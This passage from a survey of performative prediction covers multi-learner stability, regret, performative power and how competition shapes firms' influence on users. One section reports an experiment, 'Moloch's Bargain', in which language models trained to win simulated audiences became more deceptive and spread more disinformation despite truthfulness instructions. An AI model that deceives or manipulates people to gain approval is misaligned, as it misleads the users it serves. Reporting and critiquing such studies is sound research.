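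*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extends the small-gain theorem to any finite number of systems, whose gains may be nonlinear. Each system must be input-to-state stable, meaning that once the effect of its starting point has faded, the limit on how far it can stray depends only on the size of the disturbances. The theorem also requires, with a small safety margin, that no set of disturbances can pass through the network and return at least as large in every part. For linear gains, this means the gain matrix must have a spectral radius below 1, a condition that Dashkovskiy and colleagues credit to earlier work.

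*Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) proves stability in the linear case by tracking the largest of several separately scaled errors, much as Mahrous and Di Pietro do. The survey *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) reports that the result extends to infinite networks under somewhat stronger assumptions about each system, so a large number of participants is not an obstacle in itself. These theorems mostly describe systems that change continuously, so they do not directly apply to learners that retrain in rounds.

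*Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* (Wang, Yau and Wai, 2023) put networks into performative prediction before Mahrous and Di Pietro did. It uses two networks, one on which neighbouring learners partly cooperate and another on which each learner's data depend on its own model and its neighbours' models. The paper derives sufficient conditions for stable and Nash equilibria to exist, and connects them to how strongly the learners cooperate. It also finds that when the data distributions are perturbed, the change in each learner's equilibrium model depends on that learner's position in the network.

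Mahrous and Di Pietro describe one of these conditions as necessary and sufficient for linear-quadratic games, in which the data respond linearly and the learners minimize squared error. Their own Γ applies to any strongly convex loss, but it measures only the largest possible size of each effect, not its direction, so it can fail to show that a stable group is stable. Suppose one learner's prediction raises a common outcome by 0.8 per unit and another's lowers it by 0.8. Both learners retrain to the same value, so their effects cancel and they settle at 1 in the second round. Yet every entry of Γ is 0.8, and its spectral radius is 1.6.

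### Above the threshold

No general guarantee for plain retraining can extend to groups with a radius above 1. For any such Γ, if the data respond linearly with exactly the coefficients in the matrix, plain retraining will fail to settle from almost every starting point, as with four learners in the running example. A cleverer method might still work, since a learner that knew the response coefficients could calculate the equilibrium and deploy that model immediately.

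Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore try to prove a stronger negative result, that some groups above the threshold defeat every method for a time. They consider matrices of the form

Γ = (1 + ε)vvᵀ,

where ε is between 0 and 1, and v is a list of non-negative numbers whose squares sum to 1. Such a matrix has *rank one*: all the feedback acts along the single pattern v. Its spectral radius is 1 + ε. Four learners in the running example have a matrix of this form, with ε = 0.2 and every entry of v equal to one half.

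The population is in one of two hidden states. Without any predictions, the average outcomes would be Δv in one state and −Δv in the other, with Δ > 0. Each learner observes its own outcome with independent noise of variance 8Δ²/ε. The learners know everything about the system except which state it is in. In the four-learner case with Δ = 2, the average outcome without predictions is 1 or −1, the equilibrium prediction is −5 or 5 respectively, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 13.

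The proof first shows that the learners can't quickly tell the states apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how well data distinguish two hypotheses, grows by only ε/4 per round. After 1/(2ε) rounds, even the best test picks the wrong state at least three times in eight. This applies even to a central learner that sees every model and every outcome, so the learners can't solve the problem by pooling their observations.

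The second step puts a lower bound on the excess loss from confusing the states. The two equilibria lie on opposite sides of zero, each at a distance of Δ/ε. If the group's predictions are on the wrong side, they are at least Δ/ε from the correct equilibrium along the pattern v. This distance is large close to the threshold, but the resulting prediction error is only ε times the distance. The error is therefore at least Δ, and the excess loss in that round is at least Δ²/2. Averaged over the two states, every method's expected excess loss grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, for up to 1/(2ε) rounds.

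This period lasts 50 rounds when ε is 0.01 but only two when ε is 0.2, the value for the four learners. Mahrous and Di Pietro state that the theorem concerns one family of systems and does not show that every group above the threshold is unlearnable. They leave open which groups remain learnable.

The proof of the theorem also hardly depends on the feedback. If we set Γ to zero and keep the same noise, identifying the hidden state is just as hard, a wrong guess still carries a penalty of at least Δ²/2, and the same lower bound follows. The noise makes this problem hard, whereas the guarantee below the threshold assumes that learners find their exact best responses, without sampling noise. The two theorems together therefore do not show that learning suddenly becomes harder when the radius passes 1, although the threshold does mark where the general guarantee for plain retraining ends.

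Linear loss does not imply runaway influence, either. A group that always predicts zero has an excess loss of exactly Δ²/2 in every round, so its total excess loss grows linearly even though it never shifts anyone.

### Measuring the cross-effects

Applying the matrix condition to a real group requires an estimate of Γ. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that its entries are *counterfactual*, because each describes how learner i's slopes would have changed if learner j had deployed a different model. Ordinary records cover only the models that learner j did deploy, and a common cause may have affected both learners. During a public holiday, for example, two mapping firms may both change their recommendations because traffic has changed, even if neither affects the other. Estimating Γ is therefore a problem of causal identification. The curvatures in its denominators are also not directly observed.

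An experiment could separate cause from coincidence, but measuring a cross-effect involves two firms, because firm j can vary its own model but only firm i can measure the effect on firm i's slopes. Ten learners have 90 such cross-effects. Narang and colleagues' noise procedure could estimate many of them at once if the learners shared records of their noise. It would still measure only the effects of small changes around the current models, whereas Γ depends on the largest effect that any change could have. Service outages might offer some evidence without a planned experiment, since they remove one learner's influence for a few hours, but drivers may react differently to an outage than to a new model.

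Mahrous and Di Pietro report no estimates for real systems. They simulate randomly generated networks of 100 learners with linear responses, and leave it to future work to test whether an estimated radius predicts actual instability.

The theorem's assumptions would also need checking. Each learner's loss must be strongly convex in its own model, which is generally false for neural networks. The theorem also allows models to take any value, while real systems usually restrict them to some range. This restriction prevents models from diverging, though they may still oscillate.

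Γ must also stay the same from round to round. Suppose that in odd rounds learner 1's best response moves by twice any change in learner 2's model, and in even rounds learner 2's best response moves by twice any change in learner 1's, with no other effects. Influence runs only one way within each round, so each round's matrix has a spectral radius of zero. Yet an error in learner 2's model becomes twice as large in learner 1's, returns to learner 2 four times as large, and keeps growing. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that analyzing changing networks may require the *joint spectral radius*, which measures the fastest growth that any sequence of the possible matrices can produce.

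## A weaker kind of stability that does carry over to many learners

The conditions for joint stability so far depend on how strongly the learners affect one another, which no learner can measure alone. Farina and Perdomo avoid this dependence by letting the models keep changing and requiring only that each learner do about as well over its whole history as the best single model would have done on the same data. A learner can meet this requirement without any information about the others. If all of them meet it, the group's history is stable in a weaker sense, however many learners there are.

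### Regret

Suppose a learner deploys one model in each of T rounds and adds up its losses. It then looks for the single model that would have had the lowest total loss on the data it collected. Its *regret* is the difference:

regret = total loss of the deployed models − total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight.

A *no-regret algorithm* guarantees that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. The guarantee must hold for any data, even data an opponent picks after seeing the model, so it also holds when a population reacts to the model.

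Retraining on the latest data is not a no-regret algorithm. With four learners from the running example and c changed to −0.25, the outcome is 1 minus their average prediction. If they all start at 1, they predict 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while the outcomes average 0, 1, 0, 1. Apart from noise, their squared error is always 1. A constant prediction of one half would have had an error of 0.25, so regret grows by 0.75 per round.

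One of these learners alone would settle at 0.8, and its average regret would go to zero. Low regret in a test of one learner therefore doesn't carry over to the group. A guarantee of low regret on *any* data still holds there, because it covers whatever data the other learners cause.

The remedy can be as simple as refitting to all the data collected so far instead of the latest round. The four learners then predict 1, 0 and one half, and stay there. For a loss with curvature α whose slope never exceeds G, the average regret of this method is at most

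G²(1 + ln T)/(2αT).

For convex losses, even those without positive curvature, gradient descent with shrinking steps keeps average regret over T rounds below 1.5GD/√T, where D is the greatest distance between two permitted models. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

### Why the guarantee survives other learners

Farina and Perdomo define stability for a *mixture*, a probability distribution over joint deployments, each of which lists one model per learner. The mixture is ε-stable if, for every learner i and every fixed model θ′ that learner i could use,

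average loss of learner i's own models ≤ average loss of θ′ + ε.

Both averages run over the joint deployments in the mixture and the data those deployments produce. Replacing learner i's models with θ′ does not change the data.

Under Farina and Perdomo's Theorem 4, the mixture that gives each of the T joint deployments in the group's history a probability of 1/T is ε-stable, where ε is the largest average regret that any learner's algorithm permits. The result requires bounded losses and deterministic algorithms, and it holds in expectation over the random data. It doesn't require a limit on sensitivity, so it holds however strongly or abruptly the population responds.

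The proof takes a learner and a fixed alternative model and asks how much lower the alternative's expected loss would have been, averaged over the rounds. In each round, the learner saw only a sample of the data, so we can split this difference into two parts:

1. The difference on the samples the learner actually saw. Averaged over the rounds, this is at most the average regret.
2. The sampling error, meaning the gap between the expected difference and the observed one. The models are already fixed when the sample is drawn, so this error has mean zero in every round, whatever happened before. (Such errors form a *martingale difference sequence*.) Their average therefore has mean zero as well.

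Adding the parts gives the theorem. This proof doesn't need the bound on sensitivity that the convergence proofs needed, because it doesn't compare the data from two different sets of models.

This is the most encouraging result in the theory for testing learners separately. The group's ε is the largest of the learners' individual ε values, not their sum, and no entry of the reflexivity matrix appears in it. Strong feedback can still slow the learners down, because more learners may produce a wider range of outcomes and therefore a larger G.

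A closely related idea in game theory is *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over joint play in which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) notes that low regret leads to this kind of equilibrium but generally doesn't make the players' average strategies an approximate Nash equilibrium.

### Outcomes that flip forever

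Farina and Perdomo illustrate their result by extending the example of the population that responds to a cutoff to two learners. Suppose the outcome is 0 if the average of the two learners' predictions exceeds one half, and 1 otherwise. As with one learner, no stable equilibrium exists.

Suppose both start at 0 and refit to their whole history in every round:

| Round | Both predict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
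| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 |

From round 3 on, the learners predict 1/2 in odd rounds and 1/2 + 1/(2(t − 1)) in even rounds t. The best fixed model in hindsight always predicts 1/2. Average regret is 0.19 after 10 rounds, 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. Measured by average regret, the group becomes almost perfectly stable, even though the outcome keeps flipping every round.

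The two alternating predictions approach each other here, but the definition doesn't require that. If the three learners in the running example all jumped back and forth between 0 and 20, the average outcome would jump between 1 and 19. Each prediction would miss by 1, whereas the best fixed prediction, 10, would miss by 9 every time. The learners would have negative regret, so the definition allows this behavior even though the average outcome would swing by 18 units each round. A sensible algorithm probably wouldn't behave this way.

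Only one set of models is in use at a time, so a stable mixture can be interpreted in two ways. It can describe the past, meaning that no learner would have done better over the whole record by using one fixed model. It can also be an instruction to pick a past round at random and redeploy the models from that round. With several learners, this only works if they all pick the *same* round. If the two learners in the cutoff example pick rounds independently after a long history, both predict exactly one half only a quarter of the time, so the outcome is 1 in a quarter of cases and 0 otherwise. A fixed prediction of one quarter would then have an error of about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the learners, and a longer history doesn't shrink this gap.

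The benchmark of one fixed model is also weak. In the cutoff example, a learner that predicted 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds would have made no errors on the same data. *Swap regret* is stricter because it allows a different replacement for each model the learner used. The two learners fail this stricter test, since they would have gained by predicting 1 whenever they predicted one half. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that algorithms with low swap regret lead to correlated equilibrium, which is narrower than coarse correlated equilibrium.

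In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) let the benchmark change over time. They study a single learner whose data partly respond to its model and partly drift for outside reasons. In each round, they compare the learner's loss with that of the model that would be stable in that round. With repeated retraining, the total excess loss is at most proportional to the learner's initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance the stable model moves. This bound requires γβ/α, multiplied by the largest share of the data that responds to the model, to be below 1. The stricter benchmark thus brings back the limit on sensitivity that Farina and Perdomo had removed.

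### The price of insisting on one set of models

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* gives a reason to accept a weaker kind of stability, even if we would prefer a single set of models that doesn't change. It shows that finding a stable model is hard for ratios just above 1, even with one learner, squared error and a population that responds linearly. The problem becomes hard when each parameter has to stay within a range, such as 0 to 1. If the parameters could take any value, finding the stable model would only require solving a system of linear equations.

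The paper also proves a limit without relying on any unproven assumption about computation. The limit applies to methods that can learn about the population only by proposing a model and seeing what retraining would return. For some nonlinear responses with a ratio barely above 1, every such method needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A single learner is a special case of a group, so a general method for groups can't do better.

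Zhong and colleagues do aim for a single equilibrium, and in their title they claim one for "arbitrary" distribution maps. By "arbitrary" they mean that the learners needn't know the map or assume a formula for it. Their theorem still requires that, between any two sets of models in the region that retraining covers, each learner's slopes change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two sets. A cutoff inside that region violates this requirement, just as it rules out a finite γ.

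Their algorithm may settle anyway, since it measures only the changes that occur. In the two-learner cutoff example, each learner would measure a sensitivity of √2 when both jump between 0 and 1. The algorithm would then raise the curvature from 2 to 4.2, and both learners would settle at 0.48. The outcome would be 1 in every round, so the penalty would leave each prediction wrong by 0.52. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns that extra regularization of this kind can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

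Finding a stable mixture by refitting or gradient descent may take many deployments, and a large platform might manage only a few dozen a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method for a single learner that needs only roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. Each deployment rules out part of the space of possible models, and the algorithm computes the weights of the mixture at the end. If γβ/α is at most 1, the learner can replace this mixture with the average of its models, which is also stable. Averaging fails in the cutoff example because the average prediction is slightly above one half, so the outcome would always be 0. Whether several learners could use the faster method is an open question.

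The loss also has to be convex. Farina and Perdomo construct a problem with the loss 1 − (outcome − prediction)², for which every mixture leaves a gap of at least 0.25. Although the theorem makes no assumptions about people, it does restrict the models, and neural networks generally don't meet the convexity condition.

### What users get from it

Even a tight bound on regret cannot show whether learners have shifted the outcome, because regret depends only on the recorded predictions and outcomes. For example, the outcome in one population might average 10 whatever the learners predict. In another, it would average 1 without the learners' influence, but three learners from the running example all predict 10 and raise the average to 10, the shift of 9 found earlier. If the learners in the first population also predict 10, the records look the same in both populations. Every prediction is 10,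 outcomes vary randomly around 10, and average regret is close to zero.

Regret also can't show whether the move was good for users. The calculation is the same whether the outcome is hours of video watched per week or hours of exercise. The loss measures the learner's objective, usually accuracy or revenue. Zhong and colleagues' third experiment, which simulates Uber and Lyft setting prices in 11 parts of Boston, is typical. When demand responded most strongly, their algorithm earned the two firms about $215,000, compared with $50,000 for plain retraining, partly by charging slightly less. Passengers may have benefited from the lower prices, but the experiment reports only revenue, demand and prices.

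Boundedness, which the theorem requires, doesn't protect users either. Suppose the four learners that diverged in the running example may only predict values between 0 and 20. They reach 20 in eight rounds with plain retraining, and in about 820 when they refit to the whole history. Outcomes then average 25, so 20 is the best permitted prediction and the group is stable. If the upper limit were 100, the group would be stable with outcomes averaging 121. Where the group stabilizes depends on a limit that someone may have chosen for purely technical reasons.

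Some users may also move much further than others. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) considers a single learner that predicts separately for people with different features x. The stable prediction is s(x)/(1 − β(x)). This is the running example's formula, except that each group has its own undisturbed average s(x) and feedback strength β(x). If s(x) = 1 for two groups, the one with β = 0.1 moves up by 0.11 and the one with β = 0.9 moves up by 9, about 80 times as far. The learner's predictions are still right on average for both groups.

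Farina and Perdomo also extend their single-learner theorem to populations that respond to past models as well as the current one. A music listener's taste may depend on every playlist a platform has ever recommended. The proof hardly changes, because it doesn't depend on the same model always producing the same data. But the guarantee is so general that it doesn't rule out people's tastes drifting permanently in any direction.

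Low regret rules out some harm. If a navigation app's arrival times are always ten minutes too early, and a fixed correction within the app's permitted range would remove the error, the app has high regret. A low-regret algorithm would have to fix this, which would help drivers who rely on those times. However, regret is calculated with the drivers' behaviour held fixed, although they might have chosen other roads if the app had shown them corrected times. Low regret therefore doesn't establish what would have happened with the correction, let alone with no app at all.

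## What competition for users does to influence

*Performative power* measures how much a single firm could change people's behaviour by acting differently, which regret does not measure. We can therefore use performative power to study whether competition reduces a firm's influence.

One view is that competition limits firms' influence on users, because a firm that demands too much of its users, or serves them badly, loses them to a competitor. The opposing view is that firms competing for an audience have more reason to influence people, and that each new competitor adds another source of influence. Theorems and experiments support both views. The two sets of results differ mostly in whether each user picks one provider or keeps using several.

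### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's power over a population U as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as the models it could deploy. z(u) describes person u currently, and z_f(u) describes the same person if the firm takes action f. dist is the distance between the two descriptions, and E averages over chance. P is therefore the largest average change that the firm could cause in people with one action.

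An investigator has to decide which changes in users to measure. For a video platform, z(u) could be the hours that a viewer spends on radical content, or the length and type of a creator's videos. But the investigator doesn't need to define a market, list the competitors or know what the firm is trying to achieve. The measurement reflects a competitor's effect on the firm's power even if the investigator overlooks that competitor.

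In the running example, a learner that can change its prediction by up to 1 has a power of 0.3. The definition covers one action at one point in time, so it leaves out what the other learners do next. If one of three learners raised its prediction by 1 and kept it there, the average outcome would rise by 0.3 at first and by 0.75 once the other two had retrained.

A firm with little power also has little to gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that only fits its model to existing data ends up with a loss at most 4LP above the lowest loss it could achieve by steering, where P is the firm's power and L is the most that its loss can change per unit change in a person's data.

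### How a competitor can remove a firm's power

Hardt and colleagues study competition in a model of *strategic classification*, in which people change their features to get a favourable decision. Suppose a lender accepts every applicant whose credit score reaches a threshold. Applicants will put effort into raising their scores, but no more than the loan is worth to them. If they can get part of that value elsewhere without effort, the most they will put in is the difference, called the *surplus*. A monopolist's power is at most twice the surplus times the largest change in score that one unit of effort can produce, so it has no power when the surplus is zero.

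Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, that an applicant repays with probability (original score/10)², and that applicants will raise their scores by up to one point to get a loan. Raising a score doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay. The lender gains as much from a good loan as it loses on a bad one, so it wants the applicants who are at least 50% likely to repay, whose original scores are above 7.07. It sets the threshold at 8.07 because only those applicants will reach it. The 10% of applicants who start between 7.07 and 8.07 raise their scores by half a point on average, which raises the population's average score by 0.05.

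The monopolist could move its threshold a full point, which would let these applicants return to their original scores and make another 10% raise theirs. Its power is therefore 0.10. If applicants had an outside offer worth 0.4 points of effort, they would be willing to raise their scores by at most 0.6 points instead of 1. Personalization would increase the lender's power, because a separate threshold for each person could make every applicant rise by a full point. Hardt and colleagues prove that this ability gives a monopolist the most power it can have.

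When a second lender offers the same loan, each applicant still wants only one and goes to the lender with the lower threshold. The lenders undercut each other until the threshold reaches 4.66, where exactly half of the accepted applicants repay and neither lender makes a profit. If one lender then raises its threshold, the applicants go to the other and their scores stay the same. If it lowers its threshold, it attracts everyone but loses money, and Hardt and colleagues exclude loss-making models from a firm's possible actions. Each lender's power is therefore zero. Hardt and colleagues compare this result to Bertrand competition, in which two firms selling the same product drive its price down to its cost.

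People still adapt even though performative power is zero. Applicants who start between 3.66 and 4.66 raise their scores, and the average rise is 0.05, the same as under the monopoly. Competition has made loans easier to get and changed which applicants make the effort, but the total effort is the same. Performative power does not capture this adaptation because it measures changes from the current state, which neither lender can alter alone.

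The proof assumes that the two services are perfect substitutes and that applicants know both thresholds and can switch freely. If one lender's loans are better, or switching is difficult, some surplus remains, and some power may remain too. Hardt and colleagues add that firms that each have little power can have much more together if they collude, for instance because they share owners.

### Measuring power on a search page

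Outside researchers usually can't change a platform's algorithm for everyone, but they can sometimes establish a lower bound on the platform's power. Suppose swapping two items on a page changes the probability that a viewer clicks the item that was originally first. Hardt and colleagues prove that the platform's power over clicks is at least as large as this change, provided that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another clicks. Otherwise, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, researchers would have to swap the items for the whole population at once.

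Hardt and colleagues apply the bound to a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression to the second slot's average of 0.0233. The search engine could increase clicks by about 21% by changing the order alone.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power, which in this setting is a search engine's ability to redirect web traffic by reordering results. They did so without relying on a search company's own records, by developing a browser extension that randomly rearranges the search results on a participant's screen, as an update to the search algorithm might. Because the arrangements are assigned at random, differences in clicks reveal their causal effect.

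Search engines have free competitors, yet they have more than the near-zero power we might expect. One explanation is that applicants in the lending model can compare both thresholds, while people searching the web see only one ordering and so can't leave over a change they don't notice. People may also find one search engine much better than the others, in which case the services aren't perfect substitutes.

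Any test of a single learner, such as one search engine, leaves the others unchanged. A shop that one engine demotes may still get customers through the others, but it could lose far more customers if all of them demoted it at once.

### When learners count their own effect

Retraining involves no deliberate steering. Narang and colleagues show exactly how a learner's motives change once it counts its own effect on the data.

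Hold the other learners' models fixed, and let Lᵢ(u, v) be learner i's average loss if it uses model u on the data that arise when it deploys model v. In reality it uses the model it deploys, so u and v are both equal to xᵢ. By the chain rule, the slope of its loss with respect to xᵢ is

∂Lᵢ/∂u + ∂Lᵢ/∂v.

The first term is the slope of the loss when the data stay fixed, and retraining uses only this term. The second is the change in loss from changing people's behaviour. At a performatively stable equilibrium, the first term is zero for every learner. At a Nash equilibrium, the sum of the two terms is zero, so a learner will accept a slightly worse fit if this changes people's behaviour in a way that lowers its loss.

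In the running example the second term vanishes at the stable equilibrium, because the average prediction error there is zero and shifting the outcome wouldn't reduce the loss any further. This changes if the learner cares about more than accuracy. Suppose that the outcome is hours of video watched and that the platform earns one unit of revenue per hour, so that its loss is

(outcome − prediction)² − outcome.

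Retraining ignores the revenue because it holds the data fixed, so no prediction can change the revenue. Outcomes therefore still average 1.43 with one learner, 2.5 with two and 10 with three. A learner that counts its own effect predicts 0.21 too high, because a higher prediction raises the outcome. When every learner does this, outcomes average 1.52 with one learner, 2.82 with two and 11.93 with three. Each learner's prediction is too high by the same amount in all three cases, but this raises the average outcome by 0.09 with one learner and by 1.93 with three.

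Here each new learner adds influence. If the learners instead divide a fixed total influence of 0.9, competition weakens steering. A single learner with all the influence would raise the average outcome to 50.5. Three equal learners would raise it to 11.9, and nine to 10.5. The three learners could raise it to 50.5 again by colluding.

As the number of firms grows, the average approaches 10, the value that retraining alone produces. Hardt and colleagues prove this more generally for firms that have the same loss and divide a monopolist's power equally. Their symmetric Nash equilibrium approaches a point that would be stable for the monopolist. This kind of competition therefore removes deliberate steering but not the shift from 1 to 10 that retraining causes.

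### Uber and Lyft in Boston

Narang and colleagues compare the two kinds of equilibrium by simulating Uber and Lyft setting prices at 11 locations in Boston, as Zhong and colleagues later did. Each firm chooses how far to move its price from a nominal $10 at each location. The ride data are real, but the response to prices comes from a rule of thumb that a 50% price increase cuts demand by 75%. Each firm's loss is its negative revenue plus a small penalty on price changes.

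As a benchmark, Narang and colleagues find the prices that minimize the two firms' combined loss. The ratio of the combined loss at equilibrium to the loss at this optimum is 0.899 for the Nash equilibrium and 0.829 for the stable equilibrium. The losses are negative because they mostly consist of revenue with a minus sign, so a ratio below 1 means that the firms did worse than the optimum. They achieved about 90% of the best possible result at the Nash equilibrium and 83% at the stable one.

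Narang and colleagues use the standard term "social optimum" for this benchmark, but it includes only the two firms, not the passengers. The optimal prices are those a cartel would choose, so a ratio closer to 1 is good for the firms and might be bad for passengers.

A firm that counts its own effect on demand can charge less than one that only retrains. In a single-location version of the model, suppose a firm loses *a* rides for each dollar it adds to its price. At a demand of z, a firm that only retrains adds z/2 dollars, while one that counts its own effect adds z/(2 + *a*). The second firm adds less because it expects to lose passengers when it raises its price, as the competitive view predicts.

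In the simulation, firms that considered both their own and their competitor's effect on demand charged more in most locations and provided fewer rides than firms that considered only their own effect, and both firms earned more. If one firm ignored all the effects, a competitor that accounted for them earned more than it would have at the Nash equilibrium. A firm may therefore benefit from understanding how users respond, and benefit more if its competitor doesn't.

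### Training language models to win an audience

Steering need not involve prices or predictions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had language models compete for simulated audiences by selling products, campaigning in elections and posting on social media. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against audiences of 20 personas, which another language model played. One training method fine-tuned the models on the messages that won, while the other also used the audience's written feedback. Training made the models more successful, but their messages also became more deceptive or harmful:

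| Setting | Gain from training | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models did this even when instructed to stay truthful. The audience apparently preferred some deceptive messages, and training on the audience's choices made such messages more common, although nobody rewarded deception directly.

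The 188.6% increase must be relative to the level before training, which may have been low. Twenty simulated personas are a poor substitute for real customers, who can compare a product with its advertisement and buy from someone else next time. A monopolist that tested its own messages against one another and trained on the winners would also create much the same pressure. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of training for approval than about the effects of adding competitors. Competition may still make deception harder to stop, since a seller that gives it up could lose customers to one that continues.

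### Users who move to the service that suits them

Competition can also change who uses which learner. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) divide users into groups that split their time between several learners. Each group gradually spends more time with the learners that predict it best, and each learner retrains on its current users. The groups' behaviour doesn't otherwise change, so the learners affect only the mix of users in their training data.

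Dean and colleagues prove that the total loss over all users never rises. When a group moves, it reduces its own average loss, and when a learner retrains, it reduces the average loss of its users. Neither step increases anyone else's loss at that moment.

In nearly every stable outcome, each group uses only one learner. If a group divides its time between two imperfect learners, a small shift towards one gives that learner more of the group's data. That learner then serves the group better and the other serves it worse, so the shift continues. A group can keep using two learners only if both are already ideal for it, and even then a tiny change in the groups' data would upset the balance.

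A stable outcome can be far from the best one. Dean and colleagues give an example with three groups and two learners in which the gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose, for instance, that two groups, each with 45% of users, have ideal models at 0 and 1, and a third group, with the remaining 10%, has its ideal model at 6. A group's loss is the squared distance between its ideal model and the one it uses. The total loss is lowest, at 0.225, when the two large groups share a learner at 0.5 and the small group has the other to itself. But the learners can also settle with one at 0, serving only the first group, and the other at 1.91, serving the remaining two. The second group has no reason to switch, since it is 0.91 from its current learner and 1 from the alternative. The total loss is then 2.05, about nine times the minimum.

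Adding learners usually improves predictions overall, but not for every group. Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and repeatedly split one learner into two. Total loss fell as the number of learners grew, but some groups got worse predictions.

This sorting could greatly reduce joint influence. If each of the three learners in the running example served a separate third of the population, and the thirds didn't affect one another, outcomes would average 1.43 in each third instead of 10. But Dean and colleagues note that a "group" in their model may also be a type of task. One assistant might become better at creative writing and another at homework questions. Each task would then have a single provider, but a student who does both would still use two assistants.

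### Why users may not leave

Users' ability to leave restrains a platform only if they have a better alternative. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) studies two platforms that learn which recommendations are good by trying them on users. Each platform commits to a *bandit algorithm*, a rule that balances trying uncertain options against repeating those that have worked. Every user then joins one platform and stays there.

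A platform with more users has more data, so it can offer good recommendations even with a poor algorithm. Suppose the best algorithm is worth 10 to each user if it learns from everyone and 6 if it learns from one person. A platform that has attracted everyone could keep them with an algorithm worth only 7. All the users would be better off if they moved together to a competitor with the best algorithm, but anyone who moved alone would get at most 6. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that equilibria exist at every level of quality from the single-user optimum (6 here) to the all-user optimum (10), and that none exist outside this range.

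In the lending model's terms, the data advantage is a surplus over the alternative, and that surplus gives a firm room for power. Making the platforms share their data would remove this advantage but create another problem. Trying uncertain options leaves the user who gets them worse off but helps everybody else, so each user prefers a platform that experiments less and relies on the other platform's data. Jagadeesan and colleagues construct cases in which, for this reason, every symmetric equilibrium falls short of the best outcome for users as a whole.

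Competing platforms may also offer users the same underlying product. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) examines platforms that license a generative model from a common pool, as Canva does for image generation. Each user picks the platform whose model scores highest for them, or picks at random among those tied. A platform's payoff is the number of users it attracts, weighted by how well its model serves them.

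Whether the platforms choose different models depends on which users each model serves well. One of Wei and colleagues' examples has two platforms and two equally common types of user. The first model scores 0.90 for type A and 0.35 for type B, while the second scores 0.85 and 0.80. Although the first model is much worse on average, one platform adopts it because doing so wins all the type A users. Average user welfare is then (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85.

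Adding a third model can make users worse off. Wei and colleagues give a case in which both platforms switch to the new model and welfare falls to 0.84. A model that scores 0.95 for type A and 0.73 for type B would have this effect. One platform adopts it to win type A, which raises its payoff from 0.45 to 0.475. The other platform then adopts it too, because taking half of all users gives a payoff of 0.42, while keeping the second model and serving type B would give 0.40. Welfare would have been 0.875 if the other platform had kept the second model.

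When platforms converge like this, switching does little to protect users from influence. Someone who leaves one platform for the other gets the same model, and the model's provider could influence the users of both platforms with a single update. Each platform's measured power might be close to zero, because the power lies with a firm that users never deal with directly.

### Users who keep several providers

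The results of Dean, Jagadeesan and Wei and their colleagues, and the zero-power theorem, all assume that each user, or at least each task, ends up with one provider. But in the running example, every learner acts on everyone. We can see how much the assumption matters by changing how many learners act on each user in the lending example.

Now suppose applicants want a loan from *each* lender, as students might want offers from several universities. An applicant who reaches both thresholds gets two loans, so applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to two points. A lender no longer loses applicants when its competitor's threshold is lower. Both lenders can therefore set their thresholds at 9.07 and select the same applicants a monopolist would, those with original scores above 7.07.

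| Market | Threshold | Power of each lender | Average rise in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lender | 8.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Two lenders, applicants want one loan | 4.66 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Two lenders, applicants want both loans | 9.07 | at least 0.15 | 0.20 |

If applicants want both loans, adding a second lender quadruples the average rise in scores and gives each lender more power over scores. For example, if one lender set its threshold out of reach, applicants who started between 7.07 and 8.07 would stop trying to raise their scores, and the average score would fall by 0.15.

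The number of firms in a market doesn't show whether competition limits their influence, and neither does the number a person uses. A passenger may check two ride-hailing apps before every trip and then take only one ride, so each firm risks losing the fare if it charges too much. But someone who asks two assistants for advice on the same decision can take in both answers, so one assistant can influence the user without the other losing them.

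## When limits on influence add up and when they do not

Suppose a user consults two assistants, and a regulator lets each shift the user's opinion by at most 5 points on a 100-point scale. Whether their combined shift is limited to 10 points depends on the baseline, the alternative world with which the regulator compares the user's opinion.

### Three baselines for one limit

Let x(S) be a user's opinion when the systems in the set S act on them. N is the set of all n systems in use, and x(∅) is the opinion that the user would hold without any system. The joint shift is the distance between x(N) and x(∅). A rule that system i may shift the user by at most δᵢ could mean any of the following:

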